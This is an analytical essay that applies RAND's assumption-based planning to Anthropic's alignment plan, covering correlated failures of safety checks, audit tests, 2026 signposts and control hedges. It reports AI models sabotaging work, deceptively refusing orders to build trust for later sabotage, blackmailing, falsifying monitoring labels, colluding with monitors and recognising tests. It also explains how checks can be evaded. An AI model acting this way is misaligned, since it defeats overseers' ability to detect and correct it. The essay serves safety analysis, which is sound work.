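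| Convergence | Developers change plans, as Bowman proposes. | Stronger models are harder to align. | Partly | Yes |
| Stopping | Warnings change nothing. | A competitor pulls ahead. | Yes | Yes |
| Containment | Monitoring has to begin earlier. | A model in testing gains access it should not have. | Partly | Yes |
| Near-human ability | Models may find ways round the checks that no human tester imagined. | Progress continues. | Yes | Yes |
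| Readable reasoning | Checks that rely on written reasoning weaken, and others remain. | Developers adopt designs that reason less in words. | Partly | Yes |

Every assumption is vulnerable, even though the horizon is less than a tenth as long as the one for Army 21, so the vulnerability test doesn't eliminate any of them. The negation test is more useful, especially when planners also ask whether they would notice the failure. The developers will notice if retraining never converges, because the model will keep failing its audits, but a model that has only learned to pass the audits will give them the results they hoped for.

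Detection has the best evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues described a blind test of Anthropic's own audit. They trained three versions of a model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A human auditor had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

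The automated agent working alone flagged only one of the three. It nearly always noted the sabotage when it summarized individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into one report. The human found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The saboteurs were also easy cases, because the researchers had not trained them to hide from an audit.

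Detection fails when every check misses. The independence assumption is meant to rule this out, so actions that protect independence also protect detection. Unreadable reasoning matters mostly because it could weaken several checks at once, so it also falls under independence. That leaves four assumptions to examine further: independence, improvement, stopping and near-human ability.

### When one cause blinds every check

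Suppose a developer runs three checks on a misaligned model, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing the problem. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose that in 5 per cent of cases a single cause blinds all three, and that they fail independently the rest of the time. The chance that all three miss is then:

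0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576

That is 5.8 per cent, about seven times higher. (Each check now misses 24 per cent of the time overall, because the blind cases come on top of the ordinary misses. If each is held to 20 per cent overall, the combined figure is still 5.4 per cent.)

The common cause also determines which improvements are worth making. The table starts from the 5.8 per cent case and changes one thing at a time.

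| Change | Chance that every check misses |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8% |
| Run six checks instead of three | 5.0% |
| Halve each check's own miss rate, to 10% | 5.1% |
| Halve the common cause, to 2.5% of cases | 3.3% |

If the checks were independent, going from three to six would cut the miss rate from 0.8 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. Here it achieves almost nothing, because adding checks of the same kind cannot bring the miss rate below 5 per cent. A developer who assumes the checks are independent would therefore keep adding more when it should be looking for what they have in common.

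Several common causes are possible. A model might recognise that it is being tested, which would affect every behavioural check. The same AI system might write the tests, grade the answers and summarise the results. In the sabotage test, the summary was a more ordinary shared weak point, since it could hide whatever the individual tests had found.

A model may also be the common cause. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* warns that a monitor's failures might be concentrated in the episodes where the monitored model behaves maliciously, because the model subverts the monitor or colludes with it. The miss rate measured on ordinary cases would then be much lower than the miss rate in those episodes.

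Developers can look for a common cause of failure by building misaligned models on purpose and running all the checks on each, but they need many models. If a common cause makes the checks fail on 5 per cent of such models, a test with three models has only a 14 per cent chance of including an example. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes 59 models. Anthropic released a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours in March 2026, which is about the right number, but researchers chose which behaviours to implant. A model that became misaligned by accident might defeat the checks in a way that none of these models does.

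Dung and Mai's comparison of seven alignment techniques doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only training and design methods, not monitoring or safety evaluations. Somebody could draw up a similar table for the bumpers, with a row for each check and a column for each thing that might make it fail.

### Step 3: signposts and the events of 2026

RAND wants signposts to be clear and hard to fake. For this plan, the easiest signpost to define concerns stopping, because companies publish their commitments. A suitable one would be the developer weakening a written promise to hold back a model.

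That happened in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the policy sets no condition that a model must meet before release. He also worries that Anthropic will no longer keep itself practically able to pause.

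The sign is genuine, since a company has little reason to pretend that its promises are weaker than they are, but its meaning is less clear. Anthropic changed what it promises, which is not the same as ignoring a failed audit, and Bowman had already written that developers should investigate more risks when they know competitors are not taking much greater risks. Still, the plan now relies more on the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time. A more direct signpost would be the company releasing a model before its own auditors have explained a serious warning sign. Outsiders could watch for that only if the auditors' findings were published.

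A signpost for the independence assumption would be any event that weakens several checks at once. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become less monitorable. This is a clear warning sign for the readable-reasoning assumption, and it is credible because the admission is unflattering to OpenAI. It is only corroborating evidence for Anthropic's plan, since it concerns another developer's model. It is still relevant, because Bowman offers the plan to AGI developers in general, and his argument that a model could hardly evade every check rests partly on current trends in model design.

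There were signs at Anthropic too. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists among its subjects that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure. When graders reward or penalise what a model writes while reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make every check based on that reasoning somewhat less useful. It also lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, which bears on containment.

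Improvement is the hardest of the four to monitor, because a model that has really improved and one that has only learned to pass the test can get the same score. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on a test in which earlier models sometimes resorted to blackmail, with Opus 4 doing so up to 96 per cent of the time. The company also found that training on situations like those in the test can suppress the bad behaviour without necessarily changing what a model does elsewhere.

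A perfect score on a familiar test can be weak evidence that a model has really improved, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model that has really improved would pass the test 95 per cent of the time, and one that has only learned the test would pass 90 per cent of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability of real improvement from 50 to only 51 per cent. If they would instead pass an unfamiliar test 90 and 40 per cent of the time respectively, a pass on that test raises the probability to 69 per cent. Planners should therefore watch for a gap between a model's results on familiar tests and on new ones.

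They can also watch for leaks. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research from May and June 2026, reports that training data describing how evaluations work led models to score as safer on benchmarks, and that a new technique revealed unspoken awareness of being tested during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it.

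Another signpost is the number of retraining rounds a model needs. Bowman worries that each round puts a little selection pressure on the checks. He thinks a full set of excellent checks might survive thousands of rounds. With only two or three checks, he thinks a handful of rounds could be enough to let a misaligned model through.

An invented example shows why the number of rounds a model takes to pass is informative. Suppose half of all misaligned models are easy to fix and half are hard. Of the easy models still failing, each round repairs 60 per cent, teaches 10 per cent to hide the problem and leaves 30 per cent failing. Of the hard ones, each round repairs 5 per cent, teaches 5 per cent to hide it and leaves 90 per cent failing. About 19 per cent of the models that pass after one round are hiding the problem, compared with 47 per cent of those that first pass after five. By then nearly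 all the easy models have already passed, so a model that passes late is probably a hard one.

The assumption of near-human ability also has a dated signpost. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. That is one narrow problem, and Bowman means broad superiority at reasoning, but the problem is in AI safety, the field he was especially worried about.

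### Steps 4 and 5: shaping and hedging

The table gives one shaping action and one hedging action for each of the four assumptions. Several of the actions come from the essay or from research already described, and the others are suggestions.

| Assumption | Shaping action, to keep it true | Hedging action, in case it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Choose checks by how differently they fail, and keep at least one out of all training. | Limit what the model can do, so that it could not cause a disaster even if every check had missed. |
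| Improvement | Train on varied situations and on the reasons for good behaviour, not on the tests. | Hold some unused checks in reserve for the last rounds. |
| Stopping | Keep an older model in service, so that holding back a new one costs less. | Agree now on reduced permissions for any model released with a warning unresolved. |
| Near-human ability | Delay much stronger models until people have tried to defeat the checks. | Put today's models to work on methods for overseeing stronger ones. |

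Dung and Mai support the shaping action for independence, arguing that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The table in the previous calculation also supports this action, since reducing the common cause helped most.

The hedge for independence comes from AI control, a research programme that designs safeguards to work even if the model is thoroughly misaligned. Bowman treats control as a related agenda and expects to share some of its work, but he would build safeguards selectively, in response to evidence of misalignment. That is risky if independence has failed, because there would be no evidence to respond to. Under RAND's logic tree, the developer should consider building the safeguards now, because there would be no warning and, after a disaster, no time to build them.

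Bowman himself suggests the reserve checks in a footnote, where he proposes introducing new checks late in the process if many rounds have been necessary. The hedge works only if the developers prepare these checks beforehand and keep descriptions of them out of anything the model trains on. Publishing a paper about the checks could easily put those descriptions into the training data.

Whether an action shapes or hedges the assumption that Anthropic will stop depends on who is planning. Keeping an older model in service makes Anthropic more likely to hold back a new one, so for Anthropic's planners it is a shaping action. A government that doubts the company will stop needs its own hedge, such as the legal power to stop a release. Bowman wants developers to share what they learn when a check fails, so that governments can respond with full knowledge of the risk. The hedge would require both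 that information and the power to act.

A developer has the least control over the pace of capabilities, because delaying its own stronger models does not delay a competitor's. This makes the hedge more important. Bowman expects that by the time models are far beyond human experts, developers will have early AGI systems that can automate much of the safety research. The hedge therefore depends on those early systems being aligned, which in turn depends on the other three assumptions. If independence fails and nobody notices, the developer may hand the work of preparing for superhuman AI to a system that is sabotaging it.

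There has been some progress on the hedge. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that improved models' scores on alignment tests, but it cautions that such tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

### Where the method strains

**The plan is loose and keeps changing.** Dewar and colleagues recommend their method for plans that are nearly ready to carry out, and an alignment agenda is looser. Bowman's essay sets priorities but does not fix how many checks to run, what result counts as a failure or who decides. Anthropic's practice has also changed, but the essay has not. In July 2026 the company revised several goals in its safety roadmap. Three days after publishing its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to clarify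 that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the monitoring system.

Reviewers of an agenda can set a cut-off date, as RAND's team did with the Army's draft concept, and keep a dated list of the agenda's assumptions. They can compare each new version with the list to see which assumptions the developers have dropped, added or quietly stopped mentioning. Where the agenda is vague, they can examine the documents closest to action, such as a report justifying one model's release. Such a review could use the correction about the monitoring system, because it bears directly on how far the checks have been tested.

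**Some hedges take longer to prepare than the time available.** In RAND's account, planners need to look only as far ahead as their slowest preparation takes. That works when there are 25 years to prepare, but over two years some hedges can't be ready in time even if work starts today. In its roadmap, for example, Anthropic said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, though it still planned to finish the first phase of that work.

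A partial answer is to measure the horizon in capabilities instead of dates. "Until models are substantially better than people at AI safety research" will still be the right horizon if progress speeds up, but "October 2028" may not be. Developers would then repeat the exercise for each new generation of models. Dewar and colleagues allow planners to stop after the first steps, though they acknowledge that this is riskier than the full method. A developer short of time could list and test the assumptions and choose signposts for every model, but work out hedges only for the one or two assumptions that could fail without anyone noticing. Shortening the exercise doesn't help with a hedge that takes three years. The developer can only replace that hedge with a cruder and quicker one, such as keeping the model away from sensitive systems.

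**The system under observation may falsify the signposts.** RAND worried that enemies would send false messages, but it could usually assume that its own instruments were reliable. In this plan, the signposts are often the behaviour of the model in doubt. One saboteur in Anthropic's blind test was ordered to release another model without authority. It refused, after considering in its private reasoning that the order might be a test and that refusing would earn trust it could use for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers, some of which had falsified the labels used to monitor AI systems.

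The best available response is to rely more on signposts that the model can't affect, such as the developer's decisions, the number of retraining rounds and the results of planting saboteurs among the models under audit. Developers can also use one check as a signpost for another. Bowman notes in a footnote that if a model plainly misbehaves in staged situations while checks of its internal workings find nothing wrong, developers should doubt those checks as well as the model.

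None of these measures is reliable against a model that understands the checks much better than people do. A developer can still judge how much evidence a clean result provides by asking how likely a deceptive model would be to produce the same result. As models improve, that likelihood rises and a clean result provides less evidence. The developer would then need other reasons for confidence, or would have to restrict the model.

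**Authors judge their own premises.** Bowman wrote the plan and was also the human auditor in the test that best supports its detection assumption. Treutlein and colleagues guarded against bias by not telling him which models were the saboteurs, which is a good way to test a premise when the tester has a stake in it. This could not remove every influence, since Anthropic also chose what kind of sabotage to test for, and most of the limitations the paper lists concern saboteurs that are harder to catch than these.

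Outsiders are better placed to propose missing assumptions. Bowman thanks several for discussions, including Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's plan. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI assessed the alignment of each other's models, and they could exchange lists of assumptions in the same way. A rival has a strong incentive to notice that a plan depends on its author's willingness to stop, but less incentive to question a premise that its own plan shares, so the exchange should include people who work for neither company.

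This exercise has the opposite weakness, because Bowman has not reviewed its list of assumptions. RAND's analysts discussed their Army 21 list with the people who wrote the concept until the two groups agreed on it. Bowman might reply that Anthropic already monitors models before release, or that "largely independent" meant something more modest than the independence used in the calculation. He might also add an assumption about how the audits are run, which no outsider could infer from a single essay.
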